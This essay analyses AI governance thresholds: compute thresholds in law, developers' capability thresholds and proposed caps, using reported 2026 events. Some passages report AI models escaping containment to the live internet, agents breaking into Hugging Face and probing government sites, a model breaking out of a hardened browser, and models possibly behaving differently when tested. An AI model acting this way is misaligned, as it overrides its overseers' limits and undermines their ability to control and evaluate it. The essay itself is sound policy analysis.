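Other measures do worse than compute on at least one criterion. Capability tests are more directly related to the hazard, but a developer can run them only once it has a model, and it can choose tests that give a favourable result. Direct estimates of risk are more closely related still, but there is little historical data to base them on. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also warns that such estimates may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line.

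Under Heim and Koessler's principle, a cruder proxy should trigger less burdensome and more provisional duties. Compute can justify requiring a company to notify a regulator and examine its model. It can also justify some precautions, as long as the company may drop them if they prove unnecessary. Compute alone should not determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs.

Suppose that developers release 1,000 models in a year and 20 have a dangerous ability. A regulator's compute threshold selects 50 models for testing, including 16 of the 20. If a thorough test costs $1 million, testing those 50 instead of all 1,000 reduces the total cost from $1 billion to $50 million. About a third of the tested models turn out to be dangerous, which is a high proportion for an indicator, but four dangerous models go untested.

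Governor Newsom questioned this approach when he vetoed SB 1047, asking whether officials should evaluate a system's actual risks regardless of cost and compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the next month, replies that someone still has to decide which models to evaluate. Testing every new model would burden start-ups most and use thousands of evaluations on models that predictably pose no such risk. This is a good argument against replacing the filter with tests, but it doesn't show that the filter catches enough of the dangerous models.

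Heim and Koessler compare compute thresholds with rules in other fields, but their examples are of different kinds. The US Environmental Protection Agency studies a contaminant's ecological risk in depth only if the contaminant exceeds a screening concentration, which is an indicator threshold. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their systemic risks. That user threshold sets the rule's scope, though a platform can leave that scope by losing users.

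Parts of the case are now out of date. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining, the large first stage, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and rarely more than 14%. Developers have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pretraining compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, so the Commission's cumulative count now looks like the better choice. Outside checking is also more limited than the two researchers thought it could be. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the existing regimes rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of verifying them.

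### Sara Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, criticised compute thresholds in a July 2024 essay. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary for policymakers, argues that the link between compute and harm is weak at two points, because a model's capabilities depend on more than compute and the harm it causes depends on more than its capabilities.

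Cohere argues that a model's capability depends on better data, new designs and improvements after the main training run, as well as on compute. It also lists small models that beat much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model's parameter count does not determine how much compute its training took. By the usual formula, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes as many operations as training a 120-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion. Cohere also has a stake in the argument, since the successful small models it cites include its own. Later and better evidence nevertheless confirms the broader point.

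Cohere says the link between a model's capability and harm depends on the training data, the safety work and the setting in which people use the model. It contrasts compute thresholds with those in medicine and aviation, such as thresholds for low birth weight or the height of an obstacle near a runway, where the measured quantity has a clear, well-evidenced relationship to harm. It expects developers to game a fixed threshold and officials to spend time on large, harmless models while neglecting present problems.

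Heim and Koessler concede that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. They describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss (a model's error in predicting text), loss with capability, and capability with risk. The overall correlation can be much weaker than any single step. For example, if each of the three correlations were 0.8 and nothing else connected the quantities, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

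The disagreement is over how good a proxy compute has to be when exceeding the threshold leads only to closer scrutiny. Hooker's criticism would be decisive against using compute as a critical limit, but it matters less for an indicator, as long as most dangerous models exceed the threshold. Whether they do is a factual question, and the evidence has changed since 2024.

### How well compute tracks capability

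The largest comparison, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates each model's training compute and compares it with the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models and 45% among those from major developers, but 80–90% among the highest-scoring models.

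These figures are compatible. The compute behind the best models grew roughly 5,000-fold over the period, which outweighed every other influence on their performance. The other influences matter much more among models of similar size. After allowing for compute, developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as models at the 10th percentile would with 41 times more compute.

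By their estimates, a tenfold increase in compute raises a model's score from 50% to about 69%. On the same scale, two models with identical compute, one at each end of the 41-fold range, might score about 65% and 35%. Compute is therefore a good way to identify the few record-setting models, but it ranks the rest poorly.

The data end in March 2025, and the method counts only the main training run, so the study largely misses the growth of reinforcement learning. More recently, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That figure includes training after the first stage, according to a LessWrong discussion (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

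Most of Anthropic's models for the year are thus too small to count individually as frontier models in California. A company with one model above 10^26 can still have duties as a developer, but its smaller models would not need the document required with each new frontier model. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that reliance on the 10^26 line had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside regulation (reported in Chinese by IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

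Anthropic favours a 10^25 threshold, so it has a reason to stress this point. But McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, and companies usually keep such figures secret from competitors. The word "most" in the disclosure also allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, guesses that the largest Claude models used more than 10^26. If so, compute may still identify the strongest models but miss others that are nearly as strong.

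Most of Anthropic's 2026 models use less than ten times 10^25 FLOP, whereas David Sacks complained that leading models use a hundred times that amount.

Kaplan goes further and calls pretraining loss "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute", in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, quotes. (Loss has problems of its own as the basis for a limit.)

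### Compute spent when someone uses the model

A finished model can also do more if its user lets it work for longer. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this by giving models increasingly large token budgets for each task. It reports the results as time horizons, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. On narrow cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

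The training compute was the same in both cases. The extra computing was also tiny beside it. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 200 billion parameters produces 50 million tokens with about:

2 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^7) = 2 × 10^19 operations

If developers trained that model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, one long attempt at a task would use about 1/600,000 as many. Adding those operations to the training total would not change whether the model crossed a threshold.

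The effect of using more compute to run a model varies by subject. AISI found that on a set of health questions every model stopped improving within its usual compute budget, and it thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, as in programming. But hacking, which often involves programming, is one of the dangers the thresholds are meant to address. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing rules and finds that none imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model.

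This also weakens the tests that follow the filter. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure and might have cleared a model that could break in with a larger budget. AISI now tests models at several budgets, which is a better remedy than trying to count the compute spent running a model towards a training threshold.

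### How fast a fixed line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. A fixed threshold therefore corresponds to a higher level of capability each year. If the compute needed falls by a factor g every year, then:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today / g^t

years for a tenfold fall = log(10) / log(g)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a widely used estimate of g. It combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single capability scale. It then compares models of different sizes within three families, each built by one method, to find how much capability extra compute adds. On this scale, multiplying compute by about 2.7 (the constant e) adds 0.168 units.

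Capability at the frontier rose by a further 0.297 units a year that was not due to compute. Achieving the same gain with compute alone would have meant multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. If that rate continues, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 15 months (log(10) / log(6) = 1.29 years).

The sixfold figure is a central estimate, and Ho and colleagues put the overall range at 1 to 50. Using only one of the three model families gives a rate of about 4, while using only another gives about 20. The central estimate rises to 9 if they consider only the most efficient models at each date.

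| Yearly fall in compute needed | What takes 10^26 today takes, after a year | Time until it takes 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | Never |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 13 months |
| 20-fold | 5 × 10^24 | 9 months |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 7 months |

Mertens and colleagues provide a rough check by a different method. They found that the least compute any major developer used to reach a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years, or about sevenfold a year.

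*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) points to a slower rate. Patel and Han took a published training method and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better methods reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold fall in the compute needed would take more than three and a half years.

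Patel and Han's result is probably too low for leading models. They used only public methods and pretraining, and at most 10^19 operations, a millionth of the European threshold. They also point out that many improvements in method made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment cannot show. The result could also be too high, because careful selection of data may help small models more than large ones. The sixfold estimate is the better guide to leading models, though it is very uncertain in both directions. But the experiment does identify a difference that compute thresholds cannot measure, since two developers can perform the same number of operations on very different text.

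McCandlish expects the drift to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research into training methods. Mertens and colleagues found that improvements in these methods had contributed only modestly at the frontier up to early 2025, so past data may not show whether the drift will speed up.

### Two directions for an update

The obvious repair is to change the number, but the direction depends on what the threshold is for. Legislators set 10^25 at about the level of the most advanced model of March 2023. Suppose they wanted to keep covering every model with that level of ability. At a sixfold fall each year, the line in December 2026, three and three-quarter years later, would be:

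10^25 / 6^3.75 ≈ 1.2 × 10^22

This is below even the 10^23 that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. Now suppose instead that they wanted to keep covering only the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler give the historical growth in the compute of leading models as about fourfold a year, so the line would be:

10^25 × 4^3.75 ≈ 1.8 × 10^27

The two answers differ by a factor of about 150,000. Both extrapolate a long way from past trends, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests the higher one is much too high for most of its models. The aims also still conflict. A threshold that warns of a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, should move down as models need less compute to gain that ability, but the threshold for the systemic-risk class should move up because that class follows the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler add that regulators may also raise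 a threshold if they learn that the models above it are harmless or if society becomes better at withstanding misuse.

A compute threshold that was lowered to track a fixed level of danger would soon cover many developers, including universities. If the threshold rose with the frontier instead, it would stop covering models that were no safer than before. Cohere recommends dynamic thresholds, and Heim and Koessler describe one that would stay at a tenth of the compute used for the largest known model. Officials would not have to renegotiate that threshold repeatedly, but they would need to know how much compute the largest model used, and most developers keep this secret.

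### Missed models and needless inclusions

Updating a compute threshold cannot remove the differences in efficiency between models of the same date. Suppose a typical model needs 10^25 operations to acquire a dangerous ability. If efficiency varies as widely as Mertens and colleagues found, and evenly in both directions, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency needs about 6.4 times fewer operations (the square root of the 41-fold spread), or 1.6 × 10^24. A threshold of 10^25 would cover only half of the models with that ability. To cover 90% of them, the threshold would have to be 1.6 × 10^24, but it would then also cover many models that lacked the ability.

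Developers can also deliberately stay below a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* lists four ways to do this that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute when the model is run. Heim and Koessler's claim that compute is hard to evade holds only if a developer keeps its methods fixed.

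Compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. The revoked US executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Heim and Koessler doubted that compute was a good guide for such models, because researchers knew little about how they improve with scale. Biological tools also need about one-hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, so a threshold low enough to include them would apply to many laboratories.

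Covering a model needlessly is easier to correct than missing a dangerous one, at least in Europe, where a developer can present evidence that its model is well behind the leaders. It may also cost much less. If the duties cost a developer $5 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm when a model is dangerous, covering the model is worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 2,000. Both dollar figures are invented for illustration. This reasoning favours a low threshold for duties such as notice and testing, but it would not justify expensive permanent safeguards for every model above that threshold.

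A law that combines tests can miss fewer dangerous models or cover fewer harmless ones, depending on how it joins the tests. Suppose a compute test catches 70% of dangerous models and a capability test, with unrelated errors, catches 50%. A law that covers models meeting either test catches 85% of dangerous models, because 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, escape both. If the law requires both, it catches only 35%, but it also leaves out more harmless models. That is the appeal of adding a revenue test to spare companies with limited means. California's and New York's revenue tests can only narrow the group that compute has selected, so they cannot bring in a capable model that used too little compute.

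Some versions of SB 1047 would have covered models as capable as those above the compute threshold, regardless of their own training compute. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge" but accepts it because the field changes too fast for an exact rule. However, a developer would have to test a model to find out whether the law required testing it. A quick, cheap screening test could reduce that burden, with a full evaluation only for models that score well on it.

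The AI Act lets a regulator designate an individual model, so the rules can cover one that falls below the compute threshold. This is useful for distilled or unusually efficient models that no general formula would catch. But officials have to know that the model exists and have evidence of its abilities, which is hardest when a company uses the model only internally. They also have to test it with a large enough budget. Because they need a finished model to test, designation comes much later than a notice based on compute.

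## What kinds of limit are AI developers' capability thresholds?

The compute thresholds in AI law determine which developers have extra duties, but they don't measure how dangerous a particular model is or set which safeguards it needs. The leading developers judge both under their own safety frameworks. These contain *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties and depends on the law's compute thresholds. Its separate *Preparedness Framework* covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and does not depend on those thresholds.

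Most capability thresholds resemble the limiting conditions in an American reactor's licence, which allow the plant to run only while certain equipment is working. They aren't critical limits, even though capability is closer to the hazard than compute is.

### From a threat to a safeguard

A developer starts by describing a threat, such as criminals using a model to attack a power grid's computers. It then names the level of ability that would make the threat serious and tests its models for that ability. If a model reaches that level, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model or, at the highest levels, before it continues development.

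OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

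A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can either invent and carry out attacks on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal", or find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many such systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested its Astra model for this. Astra scored 100% on a public test, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While taking the new test, Astra discovered two other, previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

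On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. In the same announcement, it cleared Astra for release because it judged the safeguards it had added over the previous weeks sufficient. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking abilities.

The table compares this threshold with one from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and one from the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

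| Developer | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical hacking ability, as described above | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
| Anthropic | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as the existing ones, covering more kinds of use |
| Google DeepMind | The model gives people with low or medium resources enough help with weapons of mass destruction to add severe expected harm | A safety case that the company's own governance body must approve before release |

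A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", but it can still sell a model that reaches one.

### Levels before the main threshold

Developers test their models at intervals, so a model could pass a threshold between two rounds of tests. Google DeepMind therefore sets an *alert threshold* at a lower score, which warns that the model might reach the full level before the next round. In the first version of its framework, in 2024, it aimed to test again whenever effective compute had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. (Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra operations.)

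The alert threshold is an indicator threshold, set below the dangerous level by a margin that works like the one below a reactor's safety limit. Suppose scores rise by 5 points a month, testing rounds are three months apart and a score of 80 marks the dangerous level. The alert threshold can then be no higher than 80 − 5 × 3 = 65, or 60 if the test can be wrong by 5 points. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for a hacking level. The company concluded that the model had not reached the level itself, but sped up its work on safeguards.

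In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework with a yellow line and a red line. Below the yellow line, a developer releases the model as usual and keeps monitoring it. Between the two lines, the developer strengthens the safeguards and controls the release. Beyond the red line, it suspends development, release or both. The yellow line is therefore closer to an operational limit than to a warning, and the red line has the form of a critical limit. When the laboratory tested leading models that month, it found no model beyond a red line, but it could not rule out that most were past the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

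Anthropic has no early level for automated AI research, although it writes in its policy that adding one "may be sensible". Its 2025 policy had a lower threshold, which a model would reach if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company.

### Matching the safeguards to the ability

A capability threshold is useful only if the safeguards it triggers are strong enough. In 2024 the AI governance researchers Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguished capability and compute thresholds from *risk thresholds*, which limit expected harm, for example by capping the yearly chance of a given number of deaths. They recommended that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because risk estimates are still too unreliable. Dairies similarly monitor pasteurization temperature rather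 than the number of surviving bacteria.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get from an acceptable risk to a required safeguard. The paper comes from researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. A developer first sets a *risk tolerance*, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then chooses two kinds of measurement. A *key risk indicator* is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks. A *key control indicator* is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of harmful requests they stop. When the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator must reach a corresponding value.

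The tolerance and the two thresholds are linked, so fixing any two of them determines the third. Suppose that 50 groups a year seriously try to damage infrastructure with a model's help, and that the developer will accept 0.1 successful attacks a year, or roughly a 10% chance of one. Then:

share of attempts to stop = 1 − tolerance / (attempts × chance of success)

The values below are invented.

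| Model's test score | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Successes a year without safeguards | Share the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 0.5 | 80% |
| 60% | 4% | 2 | 95% |
| 80% | 10% | 5 | 98% |

If the best available safeguards stop 95% of attempts, the developer can't safely run a model that scores above 60%. That score is then a critical limit, which stays at 60% until the safeguards improve. Campos and colleagues think real developers are often in this position, because they have few effective safeguards against the worst risks and can mainly vary the model's capability.

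The second column is hard to fill in because someone has to estimate how much a model with a given test score would help a real attacker. Campos and colleagues suggest asking panels of experts, whose estimates are much less reliable than a D-value measured in a pasteuriser.

In the waterworks example, chlorine demand corresponds to the model's dangerous ability, the dose to the safeguards, and the residual to the safety that remains. The critical limit applies to the residual, but AI developers have mostly published thresholds for dangerous ability, the equivalent of chlorine demand.

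OpenAI published one measurement of Astra's safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters should catch some of the remaining 8.5%. But *Path to Astra* does not give a figure that the safeguards had to reach, so outsiders cannot check whether the improvement was enough.

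### Scores for twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recorded a score, quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion. Total scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

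They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so the calculation in the previous example has no starting figure. Most made almost no commitments to look for dangers they had not already listed. For the risk of losing control of an AI system, they tended to describe research plans instead of safeguards. Companies often qualified the most important actions, including a pause in development, with phrases such as "may consider". Seven of the twelve scored zero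 on involving internal auditors.

The low totals partly reflect the choice of criteria. SaferAI both wrote the framework behind the criteria and did the scoring, and three people are authors of both papers. A company that manages risk sensibly in some other way would lose points. The study also measures what companies have written down, not how good the commitments are or whether anyone keeps them. The finding about risk tolerance depends less on SaferAI's preferences, because without a tolerance nobody outside a company can tell whether its safeguards are adequate.

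### Anthropic's new wording

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists two thresholds that Anthropic changed that year. One concerns new chemical and biological weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), from February, a model met this threshold if it could significantly help a team with some expertise and resources to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Now the model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, but the weapon need only be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19.

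The new version therefore covers weapons that are less destructive but requires the model to do more. A model that made every specialist twice as fast without replacing any of them would arguably have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one.

The other change concerns AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, if better methods and more compute together normally improve training ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the speed of progress.

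Anthropic argues that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a threshold has been crossed, or which safeguards will then be enough, so it now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. This accurately reflects the state of the science, but the new requirement is further from a fixed limit, because people can disagree about whether an argument is strong.

Anthropic made a larger change in February. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that under the original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. That commitment had the form of a critical limit. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. For the new-weapons threshold,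 for example, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop well-funded attackers from stealing the model, but promises only to extend its existing protections.

Anthropic reasons that the danger depends on every developer. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would determine the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen. It has also made some commitments that apply only when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

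Stelling and colleagues had objected to this kind of reasoning before Anthropic's February revision. They found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, which can lower standards across the industry if they all do it. They also found that companies had weakened commitments without a clear explanation. Anthropic did explain its change, and its argument about acting alone is plausible. But the commitment is most needed when competitors press ahead, and that is when it lapses. As with banks' capital buffers, a regulator could reduce the problem by changing the requirement for every company at once.

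### Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

Anthropic calls its threshold for known weapons CB-1 and its threshold for new weapons CB-2. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September, the company concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2, a more capable model.

Teams had used Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios, presumably as harmless stand-ins for weapons work. One involved viruses that infect bacteria and the other involved rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

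| Evidence | Result | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 | Towards the threshold |
| Participants who thought the task impossible in 16 hours without it | 27 of 32 | Towards the threshold |
| Highest feasibility score for any team's report | 3 out of 10 | Away from it |
| Graders' view of the model's judgement | Overrated how new its ideas were; cited papers of little relevance | Away from it |

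The evidence fits Anthropic's conclusion, because the plans rated no higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility and a world-leading specialist would do better. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what result would have triggered the threshold, and doubts that these methods would catch a sudden improvement in advance.

Anthropic could answer the first point by publishing a rule before the tests. A hypothetical rule might treat CB-2 as crossed if two of three graders give any report at least 6 out of 10 for feasibility. A fixed rule could be wrong, or could lead a company to train its models towards the test. But without one, a developer can explain away each small increase, and readers can't tell whether its decision was cautious or just convenient.

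Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about the AI research threshold. A few days earlier METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. If 1.9 measured the pace of progress, the ninefold yearly improvement in Anthropic's example would become about 65-fold (9^1.9), short of the required 81. The upper estimate would put it far above 81, so it is hard to justify saying confidently that the threshold has not been crossed. However, Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest pace sustained without much help from AI, so the two measurements may not match.

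### Capability thresholds and critical limits

Crossing a capability threshold shows that a model could do serious harm if its safeguards failed, not that they have failed. OpenAI began to treat Astra as possibly Critical on 7 August and at once required monitoring whenever the model used tools. It cleared the model for release on 1 September with stronger safeguards but the same dangerous ability. A critical limit works differently, because a dairy can't make up for processing milk below the limit by adding inspectors, and so can't sell that milk.

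Developers usually respond by restricting access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and hacking safeguards, while only approved organisations can use Mythos, which has fewer. If Anthropic later found the model to be more dangerous than expected, it could withdraw both. A developer that had published a model's parameters could not recall the copies.

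AI developers' capability thresholds most closely resemble a reactor's limiting conditions for operation, since a developer may keep using a powerful model while its safeguards work. The reactor's licence, however, specifies the equipment that must work, the time allowed for repairs and a schedule of tests to find hidden faults.

Anthropic's August risk report disclosed a case where such tests would have helped. For 11 months, the company's filters for biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors, about 133 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The models' abilities had been measured, and the company knew which safeguards they required, but one of those safeguards was missing from part of the system. Anthropic revised its February risk assessment as a result.

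### OpenAI's pause

On 20 September 2026 a research model that OpenAI was training reached the live internet, although it was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company had assumed in its safety case that this could not happen and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the training run, and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools.

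The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until a person stopped it. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month earlier, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. If that rule applied here, the response took about five times as long as allowed.

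OpenAI's later actions resemble the response to a breached critical limit. It halted the process, investigated the fault and decided to start a fresh run rather than resume training the model involved, as a dairy would discard a suspect batch. It planned to restart other work only after checking the repair and testing the system against simulated attacks. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

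But a containment failure, not a capability score, triggered the response. "No access to the live internet" is a yes-or-no limit on a safeguard, so it belongs with the key control indicators of Campos and colleagues. The response shows that a developer will sometimes stop when it loses confidence in its controls, but it is not evidence that one would stop because a model had become too capable.

Capability did play a part in an earlier pause. OpenAI had halted some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test in July. In August it cited both the break-in and early evidence that Astra might be Critical as reasons for slowing down. Because the two came close together, the effect of the threshold alone is unclear.

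A third decision was not based on a published threshold. On 28 September OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The delay may well have been wise, but nobody outside the company could have predicted it from the Preparedness Framework.

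OpenAI is rewriting that framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), partly to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. On the same day as the delay, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It said OpenAI was still working towards full safety cases. Such documentation could supply the missing limits, because staff can monitor each assumption in it, such as having no route to the internet, and stop the run if it no longer holds.

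### Who can check a crossing

The developer usually runs the tests, interprets them and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. After the September incident, the company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The operator of an American nuclear reactor that has exceeded a safety limit also needs its regulator's approval to restart.

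Outside reviewers have begun to check some of these decisions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but found the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this" and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of later information, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. The absence of such reports is weak support, since a company could use a model for this work without saying so.

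Checking a capability threshold is harder than checking a compute total. An evaluator needs the model without its usual restrictions, enough computing power for long attempts, and experts who can judge the results. Anthropic notes in its policy that a model might also recognise a test and behave differently. A model's failure on a test is therefore weaker evidence than its success. Astra's escape from the browser proved that it had that ability, but a model that fails to escape might succeed with better tools or another week.

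The European Commission evaluates models against the AI Act's standards, not each company's thresholds. In California, a large developer can be fined for violating its own published framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. It would be easier to hold a developer to a published pass mark, so companies have a reason to keep their thresholds vague unless a regulator requires every developer to be precise.

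## Could a cap on compute or training loss serve as a critical limit?

Some proposals would go further than the laws in force or developers' own policies by forbidding developers to cross a line, or by making them stop there until they meet a condition. To work as a critical limit, such a line needs a number tied to the hazard, a measurement that arrives in time, a defined response to a breach, a rule for resuming work, and outside verification. The main proposals would limit the total compute used to train a model, the share of a company's compute that goes into research, or pretraining loss.

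### A danger threshold and a moratorium threshold

Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group Control AI, wrote an early plan of this kind for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit. It has two thresholds on training compute. Above the *danger threshold*, developers would work under an international regulator. Above the higher *moratorium threshold*, only a single multinational research body, called MAGIC, could train models. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) recommends banning training above 10^24 operations, which is about the amount used to train ChatGPT.

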